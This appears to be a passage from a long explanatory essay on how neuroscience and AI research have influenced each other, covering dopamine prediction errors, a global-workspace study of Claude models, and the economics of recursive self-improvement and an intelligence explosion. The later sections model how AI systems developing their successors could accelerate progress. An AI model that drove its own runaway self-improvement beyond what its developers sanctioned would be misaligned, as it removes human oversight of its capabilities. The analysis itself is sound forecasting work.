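On the first trial, the unexpected juice raises the prediction at the tone to 0.5. On the second, the tone now predicts juice but is itself unexpected, so the prediction at the light rises to 0.25. The prediction error moves back towards the earliest event that predicts the reward.

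Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons and found that they at first fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that predicted the juice but not at the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, they fired less than usual at the moment it was due. These results closely resembled a temporal-difference error, and in 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that dopamine neurons broadcast one.

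The algorithm was nearly ten years old by then, so in this case neuroscientists borrowed from AI. The algorithm also changed their experiments. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues taught rats that a sound predicted sugar water, then added a light. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. When the researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats learned about the light as well.

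Some neuroscientists still dispute the theory. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported that dopamine signals in mice better fitted a different kind of learning, in which the animal looks back from a reward to work out what caused it.

### Testing a newer algorithm on mice

In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind improved a program's performance on Atari games by having it predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Dabney then worked with neuroscientists to find out whether dopamine neurons do something similar.

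A group of simple learners can represent a range of possible rewards if they differ in how they weight good and bad surprises. Suppose a mouse gets either 0 or 10 drops of water, with equal probability. A learner that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on predicting 5. One that gives good surprises three times as much weight settles on 7.5, where a good surprise of 2.5 counts as much as a bad one of 7.5. A learner with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If 6 drops then arrive, the learner predicting 7.5 has a negative error and the other two have positive errors.

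The older theory holds that all dopamine neurons use the same prediction, so they should all switch from firing less to firing more at about the same reward size. Dabney and colleagues (2020) checked this in recordings from mice that received seven different amounts of liquid, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in an unpredictable order.

The switching points differed from neuron to neuron by more than noise could explain. Neurons with high switching points also responded more strongly to good surprises relative to bad ones, as the new theory requires. The researchers could also reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

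This is strong evidence that AI research can produce hypotheses about the brain, since few people would have looked for this pattern without the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses the algorithm, because the recordings came from earlier experiments, and in 2024 Heiko Schütt and colleagues showed that neurons might vary this way simply to signal rewards efficiently. In 2025 Adam Lowet and colleagues supported the distributional account with new recordings from the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals.

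### Memory replay

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay for learning programs in 1992, because new experience was hard to collect and programs made better use of it by going over it repeatedly. Two years later, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that groups of neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. DeepMind's first Atari program used experience replay, storing its past experiences and training on random samples of them. DeepMind described the method as biologically inspired, although Lin had introduced it before the rat study.

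Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used the discovery that artificial networks overwrite old knowledge to explain why a brain might need replay. They proposed that the hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly enough to keep what it already knows.

### Building AGI "the brain way"

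The organisers of the 2011 AGI conference tried to bring neuroscience and AI research together. The programme, *AGI 2011*, lists five talks on neuroscience, including one on brain anatomy and one on networks with random connections. Murray Shanahan's talk was titled "Artificial General Intelligence Requires Consciousness". Two core members of ASIM, a group that wanted to reproduce individual human minds in machines, helped organise the conference, and the group hoped to steer the discussions towards neuroscience. None of the approaches in the five talks has become part of the standard method for building language models.

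At the 2013 conference, Dileep George argued for building AGI "the brain way". Kühnberger and colleagues report that he thought the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses a general and efficient mechanism that depends on hierarchical structure. He also thought researchers should start with perception and action and leave reasoning and planning until later.

George had co-founded a company, Vicarious, to do this. Its best-known system was the Recursive Cortical Network, which drew on several findings about the visual cortex. For example, it represented an object's outline separately from its surface, and neighbouring parts of an outline influenced one another. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the company reported that the system could solve about two thirds of one common type of CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs. On a test of reading text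 in photographs, it beat a deep network trained on 300 times as much data.

Vicarious later concentrated on industrial robots. In 2022 Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought it, reportedly for about $100 million, and George and some of his researchers joined DeepMind. His approach had produced some of the efficiency he promised, but only on a narrow task that suited it because letters have clear outlines, and nobody turned it into a general system.

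One company's history can't refute a research programme, especially as Vicarious had far less compute than today's laboratories. But George's advice about the order of work has fared badly, since language models became good at mathematics and programming while robots still had trouble picking up boxes. LeCun would reply that models without perception will remain limited. If he is right, George may still be right about what AGI needs.

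DeepMind started in 2010, the same year as Vicarious, and its co-founder Demis Hassabis had a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. The company borrowed broad ideas, such as learning from reward, and dropped biological details when they didn't help.

### The case for closer ties

In 2017 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick argued in the journal *Neuron* that neuroscience can help AI by suggesting new methods and by giving researchers more confidence in methods they already have. If the brain turns out to use something like temporal-difference learning, for instance, that method is more likely to be part of general intelligence and therefore worth more work.

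Hassabis and colleagues proposed a method for protecting a network's important parameters from change. They drew on evidence that the brain strengthens some connections after learning and makes them harder to alter, but laboratories haven't solved continual learning with the method.

Anthony Zador and 26 colleagues, including LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, went further in 2023 and called for a large programme of research in "NeuroAI", because animals easily do things that are hard for machines. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine the circuits for seeing and moving, and people share most of these with other animals. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as well as a real one does. This approach makes sense for robots, but it is less persuasive for the cognitive abilities in most definitions of AGI, where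 language models have advanced without mastering animals' physical skills.

The psychologist and neuroscientist Samuel Gershman has made the strongest opposing case, in an essay on what AI has learned from studying the brain. He concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, but that specific ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. The history of temporal-difference learning and replay supports his conclusion.

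Gershman's opponents could say that influence is hard to trace because it often works through people. Sutton and Geoffrey Hinton both studied psychology, and the idea of learning with a network of simple units came from the brain. These contributions are large but old. The convolutional networks that became dominant in computer vision in 2012 drew on findings about cats that Hubel and Wiesel had published about fifty years earlier. Engineers didn't need close ties with the neuroscientists of 2012 to learn about those findings, so past borrowing is a poor argument for closer ties now.

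### Whether the transformer came from the brain

There is little sign of a link with neuroscience in the transformer's history, despite the word "attention". The idea came from ordinary observation of what people do, not from findings about their neurons. Dzmitry Bahdanau has said that his version of attention, designed for translation, came partly from memories of learning English at school, where his eyes moved back and forth between the original sentence and his translation. Bengio suggested the name late in the writing of the paper.

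"Attention Is All You Need" justifies the transformer's design by its translation quality and training speed. Attention in a transformer is far less restricted than human attention.

In 2021 the neuroscientists James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Tim Behrens showed that a transformer with a modified way of encoding position is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus. The finding may help explain how the hippocampus works, but it played no part in the invention of the transformer, which came earlier.

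### Predicting brain recordings with language models

Neuroscientists now use AI models as theories of the brain. They usually give a person and a language model the same sentences, then fit a formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal activity. They test the formula on sentences they didn't use to fit it.

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models could predict human brain activity. The best transformers predicted nearly all the variation in people's brain responses to sentences that wasn't due to noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system may be built for prediction too.

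Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a serious problem with some of the evidence that language models can predict brain activity. Brain activity changes slowly, so a scan resembles the scans just before and after it. If researchers choose test sentences at random from a passage, each one has close neighbours among the sentences they used for fitting. They showed that a simple signal recording only which items were close in time could then predict brain activity better than a language model. When they kept whole passages out of the fitting data and tested on those, basic features such as sentence length and word position explained much of what the language models had predicted.

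Better-controlled experiments still find a relationship between language models and brain activity. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas, and they did so in new participants. So the models capture some of what makes a sentence engage these areas. This doesn't show that the brain works the way the models do, because two very different systems can both respond to unusual words and complicated grammar.

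Research on vision is another reason for caution. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks with better object recognition also predicted the activity of monkeys' visual neurons better. But in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this relationship had reversed among the most accurate networks, so that as engineers improved object recognition further, the networks became worse at predicting neural activity.

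### A global workspace in a language model

A striking recent exchange between the fields began with a theory of consciousness. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neural version of it. On this theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all these processes. People can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it.

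The theory also predicts "ignition", a sudden spread of activity through much of the brain when a person notices something. This happens about a quarter of a second after a word that the person notices flashes on a screen. A word that flashes too briefly to notice produces a wave of brain activity that soon dies away.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They started with patterns of activity that dispose a model to produce a particular word, now or later. To find them, they calculated

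J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

*h* is the list of numbers that represents a token at a middle layer, and h_final is the corresponding list at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. J records how much a small change in each number of *h* changes each number of h_final, averaged over 1,000 texts. Multiplying *h* by J and applying the model's usual final step ranks words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens and use the term J-space for the part of the model's activity that it picks out.

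The averaging matters because the same pattern can have different effects in different texts. The pattern for "spider" might make "eight" more likely in one text and "web" in another. Over many texts, the word it most consistently makes more likely should be "spider" itself.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" in its J-space when given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of 50 two-step questions.

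The same pattern can also serve several purposes, as the theory requires. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test covering countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101.

The clearest evidence for a division between flexible and automatic processing comes from an experiment with a passage in Spanish. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

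The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, so Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it had a special role. They split the model's representation of an unspoken intermediate concept into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the model's answer in 61% of 90 cases, compared with 28% for the outside part. The 28% fell to 6% when they also prevented the outside swap from affecting the J-space.

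To test for ignition, researchers gave the model a mathematical mixture of two countries' names. In the early layers, activity changed smoothly as they adjusted the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, activity switched sharply from representing one country to representing the other.

### What the workspace finding is worth

Suggestions from Dehaene and Naccache led to several new experiments in this work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery a landmark. They aren't neutral judges, because they helped create the theory it supports, but they also list important differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through loops between regions, while activity in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. Claude also has no lasting memory of events.

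The J-space may also hold more than a person's workspace. It contains about 25 active words at a time, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. However, many of the words overlap in meaning, and later analysis suggested that there are only about six separate ideas across all the layers.

Anthropic also invited other experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin and colleagues accept that the models have a privileged set of representations available for reasoning and report. They want more evidence that these form a single workspace, since global workspace theory requires separate specialised modules that all receive the same information. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports that he replicated the core claims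 on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model outsiders can examine, so the main result is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude.

The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that an average over many texts need not match how the model behaves in any one of them. Researchers have also begun to apply the lens to other designs. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) examines Mamba models, which carry a running summary from token to token. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines transformers that reuse the same layers and so resemble the brain's loops a little more closely.

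Neuroscientists also disagree about global workspace theory. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) mentions a head-to-head test between it and a rival theory that was inconclusive and led to accusations of pseudoscience. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. That is a reasonable worry about consciousness, though Gurnee and colleagues say they take no position on subjective experience. It is less of a problem for their claims about reasoning, because a swap could have failed to change the answer, and many did fail.

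Neuroscience's contribution to the discovery is harder to judge. Nanda already expected models to have some kind of working memory, because a network that calculates (3 + 4) × 2 must keep the 7 somewhere, and sharing one format across many parts of the network is efficient. But the researchers used the theory to choose which other properties to test, including ignition. It therefore guided their study of an existing model, though not the model's design.

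Neuroscience has also suggested a way to train models. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, changing what it would say could change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, and mostly reverted when they removed the new representations. If other laboratories can repeat this, it will be a rare recent case of a theory from neuroscience leading to a new training method.

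### Which way the ideas travel now

In work on language models, ideas now move mainly from AI to neuroscience. Neuroscientists have adopted algorithms, models and data analysis methods from AI, while the transformer, pretraining and reasoning models have no clear source in brain research. With the workspace finding, ideas have moved in both directions, since Dehaene and Naccache now want to know whether neurons in the prefrontal cortex store concepts as overlapping patterns, as language models do.

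Even the link from AI to neuroscience may be narrower than it looks. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) finds that AI research within neuroscience has gradually separated from the rest of the field and draws heavily on computer science, physics and engineering. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) finds that citations to AI-related papers became more concentrated among papers on similar subjects between 2014 and 2016, as deep learning was spreading through science. Both studies mostly cover the years before language models became common, so the link may have widened since.

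The lack of recent borrowing shows that laboratories could get this far without much help from neuroscience. It is weaker evidence that they can do without that help on continual learning, which brains do well and language models still do badly. But engineers who want to copy the brain's solution have had a broad outline of it since 1995, when McClelland and colleagues published their account of the hippocampus and cortex. They still lack a version that works in a large model, and neuroscientists may not know enough of the details to supply one.

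## Whether new ideas are getting harder to find, and whether AI can find them

If neither theorists nor neuroscientists can supply the ideas that AGI may need, AI researchers will have to find them by trying things. There are far more of these researchers than in 2012, and they now have AI agents to help. But the extra effort will help little if everyone looks in the same place, or if the remaining ideas are much harder to find than the earlier ones.

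### A study of 7.2 million papers

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that each AI breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next one would come from. They studied 7,180,635 English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, 73,089 peer reviews, and the publication records of 3.7 million researchers.

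To measure variety, they picked the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and counted how often each word was chosen every year. They then calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality used in economics, which is 0 if all the keywords are equally common and close to 1 if nearly all the choices are the same keyword. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and rose to 0.33 by 2025.

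If a field had only four keywords, appearing in 5, 7, 10 and 18 papers, the coefficient would be 0.26. If they appeared in 4, 6, 10 and 20, it would be about 0.33. So attention has narrowed, but not drastically.

AI's share of the papers also rose, from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. Lu and colleagues assigned each author to AI, systems or theory each year, based on what the author mostly published. Of the 918,862 switches between groups, 54% ended in AI, though their AI group is broad enough to include work on QR codes. They describe the people most likely to switch as mid-career, with a peak at "age 31.8". But they count age from first publication, so the peak would come in most people's late fifties.

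Reviewers' average confidence in their judgements also fell, from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because many newcomers became reviewers and experts increasingly receive papers outside their own field. But all the reviews in their data from before 2021 come from one conference, so the fall may partly reflect the different conferences added later.

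### Counting nouns as ideas

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust ideas depends on a different measure, in which Lu and colleagues treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They consider a noun established in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next, and dead after three years in which it isn't established. The share of new nouns jumped after the 2012 image-recognition network and again after the transformer, and declined after each jump.

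They also fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of living nouns in each period. The number fell slightly below the curve's ceiling after 2012 and more sharply after 2017. It has begun to bend downward again since large language models arrived, although the researchers say it is too early to be sure.

Counting new nouns is a poor way to measure new ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words in computer science before 2017, so the most important idea of that year may not have added a single noun to the count. A fashionable product name, though, counts as a new idea once enough people mention it. The researchers got similar results with noun phrases, which would catch terms like "diffusion model", but a count of phrases still doesn't measure how deep an idea is.

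The most recent figures are especially doubtful. A noun counts as established in 2024 only if it appears in ten papers from 2025, and the researchers downloaded their data in December 2025, before databases could have listed all of that year's papers. The missing papers would make ideas seem to be dying off at the end of the series even if they weren't.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) provides a partial check by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen pairs of papers overlaps. By this measure, computer science has also become less varied, but the decline was nearly linear, began well before 2022, and has slowed slightly since 2021. Both studies find narrowing, but they differ on whether it began suddenly. It would also be surprising if a paper published in June 2017 had changed what most computer scientists were writing about that year.

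None of this shows that language models are near a technical limit. The frontier laboratories don't publish much of their work, and their models improved fastest while published research was narrowing. The study is more relevant to whether anyone will have an alternative ready if progress stalls. For decades, only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks, as Lu and colleagues point out. A field that converges completely on one method may not support a similar minority working on the next alternative.

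Kuhn would have expected a mature field to converge, and Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They worry about policies that increase it, such as conference rules that require people who submit many papers to review many. In their simulation, 5 of 100 scientists write far more papers than the rest and so do much of the reviewing, and accepted papers gradually cluster around those five scientists' tastes. But the simulation has reviewers weigh taste much more heavily than quality, so the result mostly follows from its assumptions.

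### Steady progress from growing effort

Economists measure whether ideas are getting harder to find by comparing progress with the effort behind it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, applies this measure to several industries. Its best-known example is the density of transistors on computer chips, which doubled about every two years for decades. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

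Some economists dispute the general conclusion. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and coauthors, which covered more than four decades and found that American companies were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before. Ekerdt and Wu (2025), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute part of the decline to the growth of the profession, which had to recruit people with less talent for research. That part of the decline is temporary, and it wouldn't apply to AI researchers that a company can copy.

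A standard model makes the dispute more precise. If *A* is the level of a technology and *R* is the research effort, then

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. λ is usually below 1 because researchers get in one another's way or make the same discovery twice. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate to 71% of what it was.

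Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that research effort rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6, the results are:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling of A | 1.07 times as fast | 0.81 times as fast |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | 2 times as fast | 0.125 times as fast |

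Ideas get harder to find in both columns. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly they get harder to find (β) relative to how much extra research effort helps (λ). In the chip industry, density rose about 4-million-fold over 22 doublings, while research effort rose about 18-fold. For density to have kept growing at a constant rate, λ must have been about five times β. If denser chips had been able to do chip research in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated dramatically. The most famous example of ideas getting harder to find therefore doesn't count against self-improving AI.

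### Estimates for AI research

When AI systems help to develop their successors, people call it recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when this would make progress in AI keep speeding up without any further growth in computing power or staff. Progress has to pass through three steps:

1. More research effort produces better algorithms. The paper estimates λ/β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
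2. Better algorithms produce more capable models. A doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.
3. More capable models add to research effort. To complete the loop, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which requires each point to add roughly 15%.

The third step is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers estimated in 2026 that its models made them about four times as productive. In February 2025, there was little good evidence that models helped at all, and they had gained 16 points since then, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below the required 15% per point, which would have made the engineers about nine times as productive, and their estimate was probably too high.

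The result depends heavily on rough estimates. The table repeats the calculation with other figures from the same paper, including the speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 that technical workers reported in a METR survey. Progress would keep accelerating by itself if the loop's strength were above 1.

| Speed-up from AI | Strength if efficiency triples each year | Strength if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
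| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, though. It would add 15 points a year to the index, and growth in training compute would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. Since 2024 the index has risen by about 15 points a year from all causes, which is much closer to the 17 a year that a threefold gain implies. The first column is therefore more believable.

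But these are averages over more than a year, and AI's contribution seems to be growing. According to the same paper, Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in research projects with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. If the next few points on the index help much more than the last few did, the loop could become strong enough even though it has been weak on average.

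### What could slow the loop

AI agents can write code for an experiment, but someone still has to pay for the chips to run it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, therefore adds another condition for an intelligence explosion, besides the one about harder ideas. Extra researchers must be able to substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether this is possible, but the results were inconclusive.

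The similarly titled *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* shows how much this matters. Suppose that research labour *L* and computing power *K* both start at 1 and combine according to

speed of progress = (½L^−0.4 + ½K^−0.4)^−2.5

With computing power fixed, ten times the labour makes progress about 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast, and even unlimited labour makes it only 5.7 times as fast. But the exponent behind these figures comes from a study of American factories, and AI research may be quite different. Clever researchers can often learn what they need from a smaller experiment, whereas more thought doesn't reduce the steel a factory needs to make a car.

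*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that AI will speed up only some kinds of research. If training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the total compute falls by just under half. Further gains then depend almost entirely on the other process. Agents are likely to help most with work whose results a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and least with new designs.

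The same paper suggests that agents might therefore speed up measurable progress without finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new situations. It also notes that an agent trying only to raise a test score might come across such a method. Narrow progress could then remove the limit on broad progress.

Time may also limit progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that progress can't become infinitely fast unless the time needed for each cycle of AI improving AI rapidly approaches zero. If the first generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each later one took half as long as the one before, an infinite series of generations would take 24 months. But if training and testing a model always take at least a month, new generations could arrive no more than once a month. Progress could still be very fast, which is why Ord draws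 attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinitely fast.

### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. Only the lowest figure in the table above, 0.14, falls in that range.

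He also looks at OpenAI's researchers, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If this relationship continued, doubling the number of experiments would take over a thousand times as many tokens. The figures are a reason not to treat AI activity as research output. But experiments also use scarce chips, so a researcher with better tools might run about as many as before and choose them more carefully.

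In a second essay, Naam considers whether laboratories could make up for weak returns by running millions of agents in parallel. Models that predict an explosion rest on generous assumptions about the gains from adding researchers. In one by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers (λ = 1). In another, by Chan and colleagues, doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast (λ of about 1.4). Naam finds that the gains from adding agents to a hard problem are logarithmic at best, so each tenfold increase in their number adds no more than the last one did. With such returns, growth would slow for any β above zero.

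Copying may be worth more than these experiments suggest. Naam quotes Dwarkesh Patel's point that AI workers would have "perfect knowledge transfer" as well as enormous numbers. A company can copy a model that has learned a useful skill, which it can't do with its best engineer. The models doing the research would also improve from one generation to the next, while Naam's second essay is mostly about adding copies of the same model.

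Naam sees no signs of runaway acceleration, so METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is harder for him to explain. But a laboratory can double its pace by getting more chips, staff or help from AI, and then stay at the new pace. That would be consistent with his view that the loop doesn't sustain itself. He also expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

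Naam thinks self-improvement will probably need conceptual breakthroughs to become self-sustaining, and he doubts that large groups of agents are much good at producing them.

### Agents with an open-ended question

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a number, such as the speed of a training run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less defined questions. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

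One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables has changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional money to rent chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken servers and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers scored their two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

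Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas wasn't the main problem. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. One reviewer, David Africa, said its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

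AI reviewers found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The two agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Neither started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget left.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and most of the failures recurred. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they were known to be sceptical of runaway self-improvement. The agents had six days, much less than the original authors took, but they did not use their full budgets, which suggests that more time wouldn't have helped much. Laboratories have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra.

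The failures seem to be failures of judgement and persistence, which a laboratory might improve by training. The AI reviewers could supply the reward for that training if they can recognise good work. This study can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

### New mathematics

AI systems have done much better in mathematics. Jeannot (2026) gives two examples in *The Industrialization of Research*. In February, the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem he had been working on for several weeks. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier.

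Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. He conjectured that for large *n* the maximum number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than *n*. The model found a family of arrangements with more pairs than he conjectured. It used methods from algebraic number theory that, according to Jeannot, nobody had thought to apply to the problem.

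Specialists had studied the problem for decades without making this connection, so finding it went beyond searching familiar approaches. It did not require inventing a new concept, however, because the number theory already existed. The transformer and reasoning models also combined existing ideas. If AGI needs another such combination, a system that knows every field and can find unexpected links between them may be very useful.

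Mathematics has an advantage over AI research because a proof is either right or wrong. OpenAI has also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe flowing fluids. Naam reports that around 10,000 agents worked on it at once during an 88-hour run. The Clay Mathematics Institute will pay a million dollars for a solution only after it has been published, scrutinized for two years and generally accepted by mathematicians, so the claim can't meet its standard before 2028. Proof-checking software can establish sooner that each step follows, but people still have to check that the statement proved is the one they meant.

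An idea for a new kind of network comes without a proof that it works, so researchers have to train models to test it.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a stricter standard, the Einstein test. Developers would train a model only on material from before some date in the early twentieth century, then see whether it could come up with relativity. Accounts of the test give different cutoff dates, which affect its difficulty. A model trained on material up to 1904 would have to discover special relativity, though it could draw on the work of Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had most of the mathematics. A model trained on material up to 1911 would already have special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity feels the same as acceleration, but it would still have to develop them into general relativity, the theory of gravity he completed in 1915.

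A success would be impressive, as long as no later knowledge had slipped into the training text through a modern preface or a mislabelled scan. A failure would show less, because far less text survives from before 1911 than exists on the modern web, and the model might fail just because it was weak. The examiners would also have to avoid giving too much away in the prompt. Einstein had to decide which puzzles in physics were worth years of his life, and a model asked for a new theory of gravity would not have to make that decision.

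### More research, or more varied research

Automated research could make conceptual breakthroughs rarer. Agents are best at work with a clear score, so they make refinements easier to produce without making new concepts easier to find. A laboratory that wants quick results will therefore pursue more refinements. Jeannot also warns that science could become more uniform, as manufactured goods did after the industrial revolution. Many laboratories using the same few models may get much the same suggestions. If agents also flood conferences with papers, reviewers will have even less time for unusual ones.

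The opposing argument is that breakthroughs are partly a matter of luck, and agents allow many more attempts. Suppose one research direction in 10,000 leads to a breakthrough. A field that tries 100 directions at random has a 1% chance of finding one, but trying 10,000 raises the chance to 63%. Agents might also revive ideas that people gave up on for lack of time. Lu and colleagues found something similar in structural biology, where AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, added few new nouns to the field's vocabulary but brought many dormant ones back into use.

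The calculation assumes that the attempts differ. If 10,000 copies of a model all choose from the same 200 promising directions, the chance of a breakthrough is only 2%. Laboratories could make the attempts more varied, for example by assigning directions to agents at random or by training models on different material.

AI agents would find it harder to match the stubbornness of the researchers who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. An owner can tell an agent to spend five years on an approach that keeps failing its tests, but would have to keep paying for the chips, and nearly all such approaches are bad.
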